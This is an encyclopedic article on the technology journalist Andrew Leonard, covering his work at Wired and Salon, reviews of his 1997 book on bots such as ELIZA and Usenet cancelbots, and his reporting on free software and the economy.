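# Andrew Leonard, technology journalist at Wired and Salon

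## Who Andrew Leonard is and how he describes his career

Andrew Leonard is an American journalist who has covered the Internet and its effects on culture, politics and the economy since 1994. He spent most of his career at Salon, a San Francisco magazine that has published on the Web since 1995, and left in September 2014. He also wrote for the technology magazine Wired. In 1997 he published *Bots: The Origin of New Species*, a book about programs that carry out tasks on a network with little or no human input. Since leaving Salon he has worked freelance and written a newsletter.

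Most of the detail about Leonard's career comes from Leonard himself. He introduced himself to Salon's readers in March 2000 in *Andrew Leonard biography*, and fourteen years later he looked back over his time at the magazine in a farewell essay, *How I switched sides in the technology wars*. His Salon author page, *Andrew Leonard*, and a biography on Platform.coop, a site about online services owned by their workers or users, are short notes in the third person. The Platform.coop note shares wording with the farewell essay, since both list "reporter, editor, blogger" and "pundit" in that order and mention that he loves his smartphone. Leonard probably wrote the note too, or someone wrote it with the essay at hand, so the two are hardly independent sources.

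### First articles about the Internet

The earliest article that Leonard mentions in any of these accounts is a 1994 cover story for the San Francisco Bay Guardian, a free weekly newspaper. According to the biography on Platform.coop, its headline was "How to Connect to the Internet". Newspaper readers needed that sort of help then. "It's hard to explain the Internet," a reporter wrote that June in The Christian Science Monitor's *Take a Trip to the Electronic Wild West*, which described it as a network joining more than 35,000 other networks, with more than 2.2 million computers in 92 countries. Most people who went online used a paid service such as CompuServe or America Online, which kept its customers inside its own offerings.

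The Web, the system of linked pages that runs on top of the Internet, was newer still. Mosaic, the browser that brought it to a wide public, came out in November 1993, according to *The web as exception* (Stevenson, 2013), a thesis on early Web publishing. Leonard says he began covering the Web and writing for it in early 1994, within months of Mosaic's release. In his 2000 biography, he recalled a publicist from Netscape, the company behind the first commercial browser, asking whether he had been covering browsers for very long. He took some pleasure in answering that he had been on the beat since before Netscape existed.

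In these years he wrote for HotWired and the online magazine Web Review. The print publications he names are the New York Times Book Review, the Nation, Wired and the Far Eastern Economic Review. Salon's author page also lists Newsweek and Rolling Stone. None of the biographies gives dates for this work.

### Wired and HotWired

Wired began publishing in San Francisco in 1993, with Louis Rossetto as publisher and Kevin Kelly as executive editor. It covered what Rossetto called the digital revolution. Stevenson describes article after article in which digital technology was about to transform education, government, journalism or the music business. Some of these futures were utopian and some were not, but the articles shared the argument that information technology would bring freedom and prosperity if governments and old industries left it alone. Wired made computers fashionable. Within days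 of the first issue, though, readers on the WELL, a Bay Area discussion service where the magazine had recruited many of its early supporters, were objecting that its loud design and urgent tone were out of proportion to the events it covered.

HotWired, which went live in October 1994, was a separate Web publication, not an online copy of the magazine. Its staff promised "a new publishing paradigm for a new medium" but disagreed about what that meant. Howard Rheingold, a writer on online communities, and the producer Jonathan Steuer wanted it to be half publication and half public forum. Rossetto wanted Wired's editorial voice to dominate. They also argued over whether readers should have to register, and Rheingold and Steuer left soon after the launch.

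HotWired had registered over 150,000 members by mid-April 1995 and was adding about 1,000 users a day, according to its own notice in *HOTWIRED LOUNGE* (1995), from that year's SIGGRAPH computer graphics conference. Membership was free, and its revenue came from advertisers. Guinness World Records' *First banner ad* credits HotWired with the first banner advertisements, 14 of them, on October 27, 1994. But HotWired never covered its costs. Its expansion drained Wired's money, and the owners had to sell in 1998.

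Leonard played a small part in this. He had a column on HotWired's Packet "channel", which he later called short-lived, and described himself there as "your basic techno-cultural hack". He also contributed to the print magazine. *Bots Are Hot!* (Leonard, 1996), the best-documented piece, is dated April 1, 1996, and covers the subject of his 1997 book.

Leonard lists Wired only among the places that ran his work, and his author page at Salon describes him as freelancing for it. The only staff job he describes is at Salon. A 1997 Kirkus Reviews review of his book agrees with his account, calling him "a contributor to Wired magazine". But in April 1999 a reviewer on Slashdot, a news site for programmers, called him "yet another Wired reporter" (Stern, in *Review:Bots*). The mistake is understandable, since Wired's book arm, HardWired, had published the book.

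### Salon, and his first verdict on it

Lasica (1998), in *Breakthrough On the Web*, a profile of Salon for the American Journalism Review, traces the magazine to a two-week strike at the San Francisco Chronicle and the San Francisco Examiner in November 1994. Union members put a strike paper on the Web, and Scott Rosenberg, who covered new media for the Examiner, learned to code pages for it almost overnight. The strike convinced David Talbot, the Examiner's arts editor, that newspapers were no longer a creative business. He resigned the following year with $60,000 in seed money from Apple, and several colleagues left with him.

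Salon's first issue went online on November 20, 1995, according to co-founder Gary Kamiya in the magazine's tenth-anniversary history (Salon, 2005). The address was salon1999.com because a hair salon owner in Texas had the shorter one. The magazine published book reviews, author interviews and cultural criticism every two weeks, then went weekly in April 1996 and daily in early 1997.

David Weir, who helped with the business plan, recalls in *Origin Story* (2026) that the Web that autumn was "devoid of any real journalism". This is a slight exaggeration, since HotWired had been running for a year, and Weir writes that he left for it after Salon's launch to return to journalism. Still, Salon had very little to copy. Laura Miller, another founder, told CJR's *Salon and Slate in the Way-Back Machine* (2011) that she had sketched the site's layout on a yellow legal pad, with print magazines as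 the only real model. Many of Salon's first readers were also new to the Web, so early issues included a page of instructions, "How to Use Salon", which explained the navigation bar and the up and down arrows.

Leonard was one of the first to review Salon. A few days after its launch, he wrote in Web Review that he liked the writing, the layout and the choice of stories, but that "the medium fails Salon's message." He thought there was too much to sort through and that the articles were too long to enjoy in a desk chair in front of a monitor. He quotes the review in his farewell essay to make fun of himself, because he went on to spend 18 years writing for people who read on those monitors.

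Leonard may have conceded too much. Eighteen months after his review, MIT Technology Review's *Clicking onto Webzines* (1997) still described a computer screen as a poor place for extended reading. It put the typical online article at 1,000 to 1,500 words, against 4,000 or more for a print feature. A 30-second film clip took 15 to 20 minutes to download over an ordinary modem. In his Salon history, Kamiya remembers being depressed that the first traffic figures showed half the readers of any story giving up after the first page. Leonard was right about the discomfort but misjudged how many people would put up with it. By June 1998 Salon had half a million readers a month, and Lasica reported an average visit of 35 minutes.

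### When he joined the staff

Leonard wrote that "a few months later" than his review, in early 1996, he was freelancing for Salon. Salon hired him "a year later" as its first full-time reporter, covering the Internet. He doesn't make clear whether that year began with the review, which would date the hiring to autumn 1996, or with his first freelance work, which would date it to early 1997.

The earlier date fits his other figures better. Eighteen years before September 2014 is September 1996. He also wrote that he had helped Salon cover five presidential elections, and since he left in 2014, the five must include the one in November 1996. He was therefore working for the magazine by then, but possibly as a freelancer, so the count does not show which month Salon hired him.

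Other sources give two different dates for Leonard's start at Salon. Encyclopedia entries list his years there as 1995 to 2014, but Leonard says he wrote nothing for Salon in 1995, when he wrote about it for another magazine that autumn. The entries may have mistaken the year Salon launched for the year he joined. Kamiya's history of Salon gives a date that seems too late, listing "technology writer Andrew Leonard" among the people who joined when the magazine enlarged its staff in 1998. Kamiya was there at the time, so his version deserves more attention than the encyclopedia entries. But he warns at the start that he remembers nothing of those years and is not attempting a real history, and a 1998 start would leave Leonard with 16 years and four elections at Salon. Leonard's Salon author page credits him with 15 years there, but the page is undated, so it can't be used to work out when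 he started.

Leonard therefore most likely freelanced for Salon from early 1996, joined the staff around autumn 1996 or in early 1997 at the latest, and left in September 2014. He is the only source for the claim that he was Salon's first full-time reporter. The claim is believable, since Kamiya describes the early Salon as a small literary magazine staffed mostly by critics.

### The Internet as a beat

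Salon's decision to assign its first reporter to cover the Internet was less obvious than it now seems. Michael Kinsley, who started the rival magazine Slate for Microsoft in 1996, deliberately left out a technology section. He told CJR that readers tended to assume any magazine on the Internet must be about the Internet, and he wanted to discourage that idea. Salon's editors had a milder version of this worry. Talbot told Lasica they saw digital technology as "an exciting means to an end, but not the end itself."

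Many of the people Leonard telephoned had never seen the Internet, so he sometimes had to explain it before he could explain what an Internet magazine was and why someone from one wanted an interview. A reporter in that position also had an advantage, because he could form a view of browsers, online communities or programmers' habits from his own experience at a time when few of his readers could check it against theirs.

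By March 2000 he was signing himself "senior technology writer" at Salon. He wrote mostly about hackers and free software, meaning software that anyone may run, study, change and share. He was also a contributing editor at Newsweek, which he called a side gig in the same biography where he joked that he still felt like a hack.

Salon went public in 1999 and raised $25 million. Kamiya records that the staff grew from eight people to 148 before the layoffs, and that the share price fell from $15.13 to one cent. Leonard remembered his jaw dropping when his superiors announced the public offering, because he had spent the previous year mocking dot-com companies for greed. He stayed through the crash, moving from reporting to editing, blogging and commentary, and then back to reporting. He wrote in 2014 that he was still not completely sure how he had kept his job.

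### How far to trust his own account

Leonard is a good source on the jobs he held and the outlets he worked for. He published the 2000 biography on his employer's own site, where colleagues could have spotted a false title, and outsiders who mention the same facts mostly agree with him. He tells us almost nothing about his importance because he tends to play himself down, so any assessment of it has to rely on other people's accounts, and there are few of those.

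A profile for SF Gate, a San Francisco news site, credits Leonard and Rosenberg with creating "possibly the world's first technoculture think-tank" inside Salon, and says Leonard's influence reached far across the open-source world. Linux Today reproduced part of the profile. It also repeats a story the editor of Linux Magazine told at a press conference, that Leonard pushed Salon to switch to Linux, the free operating system, after a rush of readers to its exposé of the congressman Henry Hyde crashed its Windows NT servers. Kamiya confirms that the servers could not cope with the Hyde story, but does not mention Leonard's part in what followed. The profile was plainly written by an admirer. It is reasonable evidence that open-source programmers knew who Leonard was, but weak evidence for its claim about the think tank.

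Leonard's account of his own opinions calls for more caution than his list of jobs. His farewell essay describes 18 years of work as a slow change from cheerleader to critic of the technology industry, but some of his own examples don't fit this account neatly. The first thing he quotes is his grumpy review of 1995, and he adds that he had "always felt the duty and desire to be a critic." He partly admits the problem when he calls the idea of two sides "binary thinking". The articles he wrote in 1996 or 1999 would be better evidence of how enthusiastic he was in those years.

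He said he was leaving because the future of journalism was still being invented, there was a book he wanted to write, and 18 years was "an eternity to spend at one job."

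## His 1997 book on bots and how reviewers received it

Leonard had published one book, *Bots: The Origin of New Species*, when he left Salon hoping to write another. HardWired released the hardcover on September 15, 1997, according to Kirkus Reviews (1997), and Open Library lists a Penguin paperback from September 1998.

The book began as an article for Wired, according to Publishers Weekly's trade review, *Bots the Origin of New Species*. (Publishers Weekly's website dates the review to December 1996, probably by mistake, since the review lists the book as a September title.) The article was probably "Bots Are Hot!", which Christy Dena, who taught classes on the history of bots, mentions in Writer Response Theory's *Bots, Demons & Dolls* (2005). The rest of this section draws on reviews of the book, the passages they quote and Leonard's own comments, but not on the text of the article.

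### What he counted as a bot

Leonard defined a bot as "a software version of a mechanical robot", in a passage that LibraryThing's *Bots* reproduces. He added that both teenagers in chat rooms and leading computer scientists wrote bots, and that a bot might hold conversations, stand in for a person or carry out a particular task. The back cover quotes a hacker named John Leth-Nissen: "Bot is short for robot, which is cooler than program."

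Publishers Weekly picks out five kinds:

- Chatterbots hold a conversation in text.
- Gamebots act as characters or players in computer games.
- Cancelbots issue messages that delete other people's posts on Usenet, the network of public discussion groups.
- Mailbots send or answer e-mail automatically.
- Annoybots pester people in chat rooms and shared virtual worlds.

The book's first chapter, "A Plague of Barneys", describes how badly programmed bots modeled on Barney, the children's television dinosaur, swamped a text-based virtual world called Point MOOt in 1993 and sang his "I love you" song at everyone there.

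Stern, reviewing the book for Slashdot, complained that Leonard's definition of a bot also covered early backup software, the dancing paperclip in Microsoft Word and even the Wumpus, a monster in a 1970s cave game that moved at random whenever the player did. Leonard replied on the site on April 30, 1999. He called the criticism "well taken" and said the definition had been the hardest thing to work out in the book, but noted that he had openly acknowledged the problem there. While researching the Wumpus, he had asked Eric Raymond, the editor of a dictionary of hacker slang called the Jargon File, whether it could count as a bot. Raymond, who later became a well-known advocate of open-source software, gave a scathing reply.

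In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) call the book a pioneering work on the subject but repeat the complaint, using the book as their example of how unclear the word "bot" was. Leonard's "bot kingdom" includes Web crawlers, chatterbots and game characters, which work differently and now interest different groups of scholars.

Part of the trouble is that some people used "bot" to mean a program that runs by itself, while others meant a program that passes for a person or a character. Slashdot's readers split roughly this way in the comments under the review. A backup program, for example, runs by itself but impersonates nobody, while ELIZA, the most famous chatterbot, impersonates a therapist but does nothing until someone types a line. Leonard counted both kinds as bots, which gave him a richer history but made the category looser.

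### The family tree

According to Dena, Leonard begins his history in ancient Athens with the claim that "Socrates had a bot." Socrates spoke of a daemon, a companion spirit that gave him insight. Leonard found the word useful because a daemon could be good or bad, or switch between the two depending on who was judging it.

Leonard then discussed Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed in the nineteenth century. It opens and shuts a tiny door between two rooms, letting molecules through selectively, so that one room heats up and the other cools without anyone supplying energy. Leonard called this "wishful thinking on a gigantic scale" and saw in it a wish for little helpers that would do our bidding.

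The first actual program in Leonard's history of bots dates from 1963. Fernando Corbató's team at MIT ran a time-sharing system, which let many people use one computer at once, and wanted some jobs to run without constant supervision. They wrote a program that endlessly searched the machine for files that had changed since the last search. Corbató wanted to name it after Maxwell's demon, but a colleague, Michael Bailey, suggested Socrates' daemon instead. Leonard called this program the "ur-bot", the ancestor of all later bots, but admitted that many programmers would scoff.

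The idea has a little more to it than they might allow. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) explains that ELIZA was written on the same MIT system as the daemon. But that doesn't make ELIZA its descendant, and a program that looks for changed files has little in common with one that makes conversation. Leonard argued more convincingly that the daemon influenced generations of MIT graduates, who went on to write gamebots and chatterbots.

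Dena liked the approach enough that she planned to add daemons to her own classes. She also wondered why Leonard had left out Alicebot, a 1995 chatterbot whose software hundreds of people had used to build their own bots. The omission is a minor flaw, since she had not finished the book when she wrote this and Alicebot was only two years old when the book came out.

### How ELIZA turned a sentence into a reply

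Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s. The program took its rules from a separate script, and the best-known script, DOCTOR, made it respond like a psychotherapist who keeps repeating the patient's remarks back. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes the steps, and Lane and colleagues reproduce Weizenbaum's published rule for the word "dreamt", which would apply to a sentence such as "I dreamt about the sea."

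1. ELIZA swaps certain words, so that "I" becomes "you" and "you" becomes "I". The sentence is now "you dreamt about the sea".
2. It looks for keywords from its script. Each has a rank, and ELIZA takes the highest-ranked one it finds, which here is "dreamt".
3. It tries the templates listed under that keyword, in order, until one fits. The template for "dreamt" is any words at all, then "you", then "dreamt", then any words at all. This cuts the sentence into four parts. The first is empty and the fourth is "about the sea".
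4. It drops the fourth part into a ready-made reply. One gives "Really, about the sea". Another gives "Have you ever fantasied about the sea while you were awake".

If no template fits, ELIZA tries the keyword with the next-highest rank. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described the same basic method, in which keywords trigger rules for taking a sentence apart.

These steps don't involve dreams or the sea, so a user who dreamt about a gearbox would get the same questions about the gearbox. Weizenbaum chose the role of a therapist because a therapist's ignorance would not spoil the illusion. He pointed out that a psychiatrist can ask a patient to talk about San Francisco's fishing fleet without the patient wondering why such an educated man knows nothing about it.

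Leonard nicknamed ELIZA "Bot erectus" and called it the first program "to impersonate a human being successfully". That claim is fair if success means keeping up one narrow role. Brown and Duguid are more careful in *The Social Life of Information* (2000), where they treat as folklore the story that ELIZA persuaded many people to pour out their souls to it.

### How a cancelbot removed a post

Nobody could delete a Usenet post centrally, because every server kept its own copy. The servers shared a message format, defined in *Standard for Interchange of USENET Messages* (Horton and Adams, 1987), and each post had its own identifying code. To withdraw a post, its author sent a second message, called a "cancel", with a special line containing the post's code. The cancel spread between servers as the post had, and carried an instruction for each server it reached to delete the post (Stanford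 University, *Cancel Messages*).

A cancelbot cancelled Usenet posts in bulk. According to *Cancel Messages* (Skirvin, 1999), a guide for Usenet's users and administrators, the bot searched for posts that matched a pattern its operator had chosen, such as the same advertisement in hundreds of groups, and sent out a cancel message for each one. Only a post's author or a local administrator was supposed to cancel it. Servers could compare the sender's name on the cancel message with the name on the post, but a forger could copy the name.

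The bot that cleared away advertising and the bot that silenced strangers worked in the same way. By convention, Usenet's regulars accepted cancelling a post because it had been sent to too many groups, but not because of its content. Skirvin compares the accepted kind of cancelling to stopping a person from shouting through a megaphone in the middle of the night.

Kirkus Reviews thought Leonard's best examples of how bots can both help and harm came from Usenet. The helpful example was a bot that moderated soc.culture.russian, a group once cluttered with off-topic and offensive posts. The harmful one was a mass cancellation of messages in September 1996. According to Leonard's book, as cited by Brown and Duguid, a cancelbot deleted 30,000 genuine messages in one night. Skirvin also describes tens of thousands of cancellations, but he says the attack lasted a few days and blames several unknown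 people. He adds that Chris Lewis, Usenet's most prominent spam canceller, reposted nearly everything.

Kirkus described the targets as messages about minority groups, mainly Jews and Asians, but the attackers also targeted computing groups. They labeled their cancels in soc.culture.israel with an antisemitic slur and those in the computing groups "geekcancel."

The same review called the episode "technology gone horribly awry", which isn't quite right either, since the bots evidently did what their operators wanted. Other cancelbots did malfunction. Richard Depew, one of the first people to use them on a large scale, made a spelling error in his, and it flooded an administrators' group with messages for several hours. Someone else misconfigured one so that it cancelled everything from netcom.com, an Internet provider.

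### Whether bots evolve

Reviewers disagreed about the comparison with evolution. Stern wrote that Darwin's theory "clearly does not apply". Kirkus Reviews accepted what it called Leonard's Darwinian point, that any species, human or robotic, improves only through conflict.

Usenet offers some good evidence for Leonard, because two attacks there each led to a new tool. In December 1994 someone using the name CrackerBuster cancelled every message in two discussion groups and then flooded both with thousands of others. Skirvin records that Lewis, after cleaning up much of the mess, realized he now had a fully working cancelbot, and so began cancelling spam. Later a spammer, Kevin Lipsitz, cancelled posts that complained about him, which led to Dave the Resurrector, a bot that reposted messages when anyone tried to cancel them.

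But programmers made every one of these changes, which is an obvious reason to doubt that bots evolve by themselves. Stern didn't explain why he ruled out Darwin, but he summarized the story as people writing bad bots, other people writing good bots to fight them, and both sides repeatedly reprogramming. He found this banal. One Slashdot reader asked why a programmer's judgment of what works shouldn't count as natural selection. The question is reasonable, since Darwin began his book with animals that breeders had selected.

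Inheritance is harder to fit into the comparison. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company BBN, read Weizenbaum's article about ELIZA, thought it was "way cool" and wrote his own version in another programming language. The article contained the DOCTOR script but not the program's code. Lane and colleagues trace how Cosell's version spread through universities over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the Internet, while the original dropped out of sight. In 1977 a magazine printed a short version for home computers, from which hobbyists made hundreds more. Most of the ELIZAs people knew were therefore imitations, and the first important one was written from a description, which is not how any animal reproduces. The copying came from curiosity and involved no conflict, so Kirkus was too quick to accept that bots improve through conflict alone.

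Leonard had noticed the problem with descent. In a passage that Dena quotes, he called the bot family tree "a confused and contradictory plant" and said it looked nothing like Darwin's Tree of Life. He seems to have meant the comparison to evolution loosely, as a way of describing rapid change and competition, and it works well enough for that purpose.

### Whether he thought bots were intelligent

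Kirkus also thought the subtitle went "a bit far" in suggesting that bots could be an artificial form of intelligence. ELIZA's rules support the reviewer's doubt that bots are intelligent, but they don't show that Leonard claimed this, because a new species need not be intelligent. Johnston (2012), in *Webbots and Machinic Agency*, reads the book as being about life rather than intelligence, and credits Leonard with explicitly raising the possibility that bots are a new form of life. He complains that Leonard did not go on to consider whether bots might be parasites, which live off human activity and spread because people keep building more of them.

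The passages on AI that Stern quotes are gloomy. Leonard wrote that the field had partly "doomed itself" with bold promises. In the 1980s companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that were supposed to hold the knowledge of hundreds of specialists, but most of them needed more people than they replaced. Then the cold war ended, and researchers lost most of their funding. They learned that the words "artificial intelligence" in a grant application were "the kiss of death". Stern wanted juicy examples, but he thought these paragraphs could open a better book than the one Leonard had written. Given these passages, it is unlikely that Leonard believed bots had succeeded where the rest of the field had failed.

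### His forecast and his warning

Leonard predicted that over the next few years bots would become "more tightly woven into the fabric of our daily lives." He also warned that "as bots get smarter, the fallout that their deeds generate will only intensify."

Brown and Duguid quoted the forecast while describing a trend from bots that serve institutions to bots that serve individuals. They found much reasonable forecasting in such predictions, but also a good deal of "technological evangelism". They granted that bots were good at searching and comparing prices. They thought human tasks such as negotiating were different, because people will give up even a justified demand to protect a relationship. Trading bots without this restraint ended up in severe price wars in experiments at IBM and MIT. Brown and Duguid also worried that bots' owners would have to answer for decisions they could neither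 inspect nor control.

These are serious points, but they apply more to the IBM researchers and Bill Gates, whom the chapter also cites, than to Leonard. Brown and Duguid took one of their examples of destructive bots from his book. They also acknowledged that the Internet would already be unmanageable without the bots that catalogued it. In 2012 Johnston listed bots that helped decide who got a loan, scanned X-rays and monitored surveillance cameras, nearly all of them out of sight. So the forecast held up, though mostly because of the dull background bots that Stern had accused Leonard of neglecting in favor of bots with personalities.

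The warning has held up too, though the harm did not depend on bots getting smarter. Depew's flood came from a spelling mistake, and the bots of September 1996 only had to match patterns and send cancels. In *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014), Ferrara, Varol and colleagues attribute the later change largely to incentives. Programmers wrote early bots like ELIZA as demonstrations or for fun, whereas social media gave people economic and political reasons to build bots that pass for human. Johnston describes a similar shift from isolated vandals to organized criminals, who hijacked tens of thousands of computers at a time and used them to knock websites offline. Newer attacks were also cleverer, coming in irregular pulses and hiding their instructions in innocent-looking data, but money and numbers seem to have mattered more.

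### Who the book was for

Stern gave the book five out of ten, mostly because he couldn't see who would read it. He thought it was clearly aimed at the mass market, yet most of it described chat networks, Usenet and virtual worlds that ordinary readers would never use. He also thought people who did use them might already know the stories, though he had used one of the chat networks for almost ten years and still learned from the book why some of its users had broken away to form their own network. Publishers Weekly, by contrast, recommended the book to "anyone who has ever logged on and used a search engine". Its reviewer praised Leonard for turning scattered online folklore into history.

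Readers' comments on Slashdot are only weak evidence of how the book sold. One reader had ordered it right after reading the first chapter online. Another enjoyed it but had found the hardcover at a quarter of its original price, and agreed that the audience was probably small. Several people disliked the green ink, and Stern mocked the oversized initial letters that HardWired had turned on their sides. Leonard was "totally with" them about the design and recommended the paperback, which looked better and cost less.

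Stern did not criticize the writing or the research, and noted that Leonard had tracked down the people who wrote much of the software he described. His low score may also have been partly a reaction to earlier criticism. In what appears to be his own later comment, he wrote that Slashdot's readers had attacked him a couple of weeks before for being too generous to another book about the Internet, and that he might have overcompensated. He called Leonard's book "better than I made it sound" and told everybody to go out and buy it.

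## His reporting and columns at Salon

Leonard began covering free software for Salon in 1997, the year his book on bots came out, and it soon became his main subject. In December 2005 he started How the World Works, a blog about globalization and the economy. By 2013 he had returned to covering technology, and he continued until he left Salon in September 2014. His articles from these years let readers check his later claim that he began as a cheerleader for technology and ended as its critic.

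### Free software

A program's source code is the text that its programmers write. Software companies usually kept this text secret and sold customers only the working program. Free-software programmers published theirs so that outsiders could improve it, and Linux was developed this way. In a 1997 essay, Eric Raymond, whom Leonard had consulted for his book, compared this method to a bazaar and the usual one, with a closed team directed from the top, to building a cathedral. He argued that bugs would be easy to find if enough people were looking.

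*Slashdot, open news and informated media* (Stevenson, 2016) describes how the idea reached the computer industry. In January 1998 Netscape announced that it would publish its browser's source code, hoping that thousands of outside programmers would improve it. Raymond met Netscape's board and other executives, then asked programmers to say "open source" instead of "free software". He thought the new term was clearer and less hostile to business. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, was among those who objected. He saw the freedom to change and share programs as a moral principle, while Raymond defended it as a better way to write them.

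Leonard covered a later stage of this quarrel in *Name that movement*, a Salon news item from February 19, 1999. Bruce Perens had promoted the term "open source" with Raymond and registered it as a trademark. He had now resigned from the board of the Open Source Initiative, which existed to defend the trademark. Perens complained that the new name had played down the freedoms involved, and that people had abused the trademark in ways he found "unconscionable", though he would not give examples. Raymond said they had fallen out over whether to use an upcoming meeting to discuss licenses that did not fit the official definition of open source.

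Leonard thought the dispute mattered, though he pointed out that Perens had a reputation for walking out of organizations and that most people would see a fuss over something minor. He thought it had been odd from the start to make a proprietary trademark out of a term for software whose code had to be free. He expected such contradictions to become "increasingly sharp" as companies moved closer to free software.

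He had been more excited the day before. In June 1998 a reporter, probably Leonard himself, was "desperately seeking" some skepticism for a Salon story and argued that Linux could not threaten Microsoft on ordinary desktop computers, because nobody made popular word processors or finance programs for it. Eight months later Leonard called that complaint "quaintly archaic". IBM was going to ship computers with Linux and adapt its Lotus Notes software to run on it, Corel had released a Linux version of WordPerfect, and there were rumors of a Linux version of Quicken. He acknowledged that some companies might only want publicity, since announcing a Linux product was then the surest way to get into the trade press. But he called the momentum "undeniable" and thought Microsoft's applications might soon be the only ones that did not run on Linux. He was too hopeful about the desktop, where Windows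 stayed far ahead.

These two items also suggest why free software appealed to him. He wrote about it as a story of people with strong principles who were suddenly attracting a lot of money, and he seems to have enjoyed the arguments as much as the software. In March 2000 Leonard told readers that he was "having the time of my reporting life" covering it.

### Who coined "open-source journalism"

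In October 1999 Leonard reported on an experiment that resembled Raymond's bazaar, but with a magazine article in place of a program. Jane's Intelligence Review, a British military journal, planned to run an article on cyberterrorism and asked the readers of Slashdot to look at it first. Rob Malda, a computer science student, had started Slashdot two years earlier with Jeff Bates to share news about Linux. Readers sent in stories, the editors chose which to publish, and readers argued about them in the comments. By 1999 the site had hundreds of thousands of readers.

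The readers harshly criticized the article. Slashdot agreed with them that it was "lame" and announced that Jane's would scrap it. Johan Ingles-le Nobel, the journal's deputy editor, would write a new article from the readers' comments and pay the people whose words he used.

Leonard compared the rejected article to a beta release, an early version of a program that developers give out so others can find its bugs. He added that "the upgrade, apparently, will be quick to follow." The comparison appears in P2P Foundation's *Open Source Journalism*, which reproduces an account by Tomas Rawlings. Rawlings credits Leonard with coining the term "open-source journalism" to describe what had happened.

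Others have repeated the credit with some reservations. Nieman Lab's *The rise of open source* (2010) calls Salon's article "apparently" the first to use the phrase, and quotes the press critic Jay Rosen, who remembered reading it and thinking, "Wow, that's amazing." A copy of Wikipedia's entry, *Open-source journalism*, also names Leonard but says the phrase appeared only in the headline. If so, an editor may have written it.

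Leonard probably wasn't the first to use the term "open-source journalism". Stevenson names James Glave of Wired News as the first to argue that Slashdot was an example of it, and discusses Glave's article alongside the sale of Slashdot in June 1999, which suggests that the article came out some months before Leonard's. Glave warned technology reporters that Slashdot might eventually make their jobs obsolete, because thousands of readers were gathering its news and checking it in the comments. Techdirt's *Open Source Journalism*, a short post about Leonard's article, has a full title ending in "Part II", so Techdirt had apparently used the same heading on an earlier post.

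The comparison was older still. After hearing Raymond speak at a Linux conference in 1998, Malda wrote that Slashdot was in many ways applying the principles of open source to news. Jane's also headed its statement to Slashdot's readers "Open source meets open source", probably a pun, since intelligence analysts use "open source" to mean publicly available information. Leonard most likely picked up a phrase that several people were already using and helped attach it to the Jane's story, which is the example later writers remembered.

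The comparison with software works best for finding mistakes. A magazine's editors can't know everything about cyberterrorism, and a large crowd of programmers will notice errors the editors miss. Ingles-le Nobel also kept the final say over what went into the new article, much as the person in charge of a free program decides which corrections to accept. But anyone may change a free program and publish their own version, a right Jane's was not offering its readers.

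Leonard seems to have seen this gap. Rawlings quotes him as saying that access to the source material was "not what I meant specifically", though he supposed it was closer to the essence of open-source development. The quote sounds like an answer to an interviewer, and it shows that Leonard was willing to treat the term as his own.

Techdirt called the experiment an interesting kind of peer review but thought it risked publishing "at the lowest common denominator" and losing critics with a different perspective. Stevenson's reservation is about Slashdot in general, which needed a good deal of engineering before its crowd could act as a useful editor. Malda often designed the site's features to deal with everyday problems such as spam, and later found other uses for them. In early 1998, people were posting so much junk that he threatened to remove the comments altogether.

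### A book written in public

A few months after the Jane's article, Leonard tried the method on his own work. In early 2000 Salon announced the Free Software Project, a site where he would publish a book on the movement chapter by chapter. When he finished a section, Salon would post it for Linux users to criticize. Software would let them attach comments directly to the text, and he would reply and keep revising. The site would also carry interviews, profiles of the movement's leaders and help for people trying Linux for the first time.

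Salon also had commercial reasons. It hoped to sell sponsorships, and its announcement quoted praise for Leonard from two companies that made their money from Linux. Red Hat had agreed in January to take Salon articles for its own news site, and VA Linux's chief executive said Leonard had been "unafraid to ask tough questions". Salon's leading advertisers also included IBM and Microsoft. None of this shows that a company influenced what he wrote. But he had warned a year earlier about what would happen as business moved closer to free software, and his book now depended partly on the same boom.

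The book was never finished. His editor, Rosenberg (2005), in *Working press*, writes that Salon had to scuttle the project when its business declined. So the experiment seems to have ended for lack of money, and its failure says little about whether readers can help write a book. Rosenberg thought that even the incomplete version contained "some of the best writing anywhere" on the history of open-source software. He is hardly neutral, since he helped to plan the book, but he knew the material well. (He also says that Leonard joined Salon in early 1997, which supports the later of the two likely dates for his hiring.)

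### How the World Works

How the World Works started on December 7, 2005. Salon's *One kazillion Google searches and counting* (2006), Leonard's post for its first anniversary, confirms the date and gives a total of 621 posts, or about 12 a week. On the first day he wrote an introduction, an item calling Detroit's troubles self-inflicted, and a piece on polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar panels and computer chips. Polysilicon was running short because demand for solar power was growing so fast.

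The polysilicon story was typical of Leonard's work, in which he wanted to trace the connections between the world's economies. He wrote in the 2006 anniversary post that these connections kept leading him back to energy, because industrial civilization runs on cheap energy and might not be able to go on doing so. He had planned to write about China but had not expected to become so interested in India, and he doubted that he had ever said the word "biofuels" before he started. He was also writing about housing once a week on average, which supports the later claim on Salon's author page that he had the luck to become obsessed with the housing bust just before it brought on a global economic collapse.

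Free trade drew more objections from Leonard's readers than any other subject, and it was the one he felt least sure about. He believed that global trade was fundamentally good, that the details of what the United States called "free trade" were not, and that withdrawing from the global economy would still do more harm than good. He called these views contradictions, but someone can consistently favor trade, dislike the terms on which a country trades, and think that bad terms are better than none. The difficult part is deciding which terms to change and who should bear the cost, and he offered no general answer to that. He didn't believe there was "one ultimate Answer" to the world's problems and was happy to "pick away at the edges".

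He was just as frank about his mistakes. He winced at some of his first posts, including "What's So Evil About the WTO?", and repeated a line from his introduction admitting that he understood only a fraction of the issues. In the blog's early form, he was learning economics in public. Sometime after 1999, he told Rawlings or another interviewer that he saw all blogs as "one giant, nearly infinite, exercise in open-source journalism". When a newspaper reporter wrote about the economy, he said, a hundred economists would tear the story apart online, and everyone would learn more than before.

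Salon does not give an end date for Leonard's blog, *How the World Works*, but one of his newest posts in its archive is about the end of Steve Jobs's time at Apple. Jobs resigned as chief executive in August 2011, so the blog probably lasted a little under six years, until about the end of that summer.

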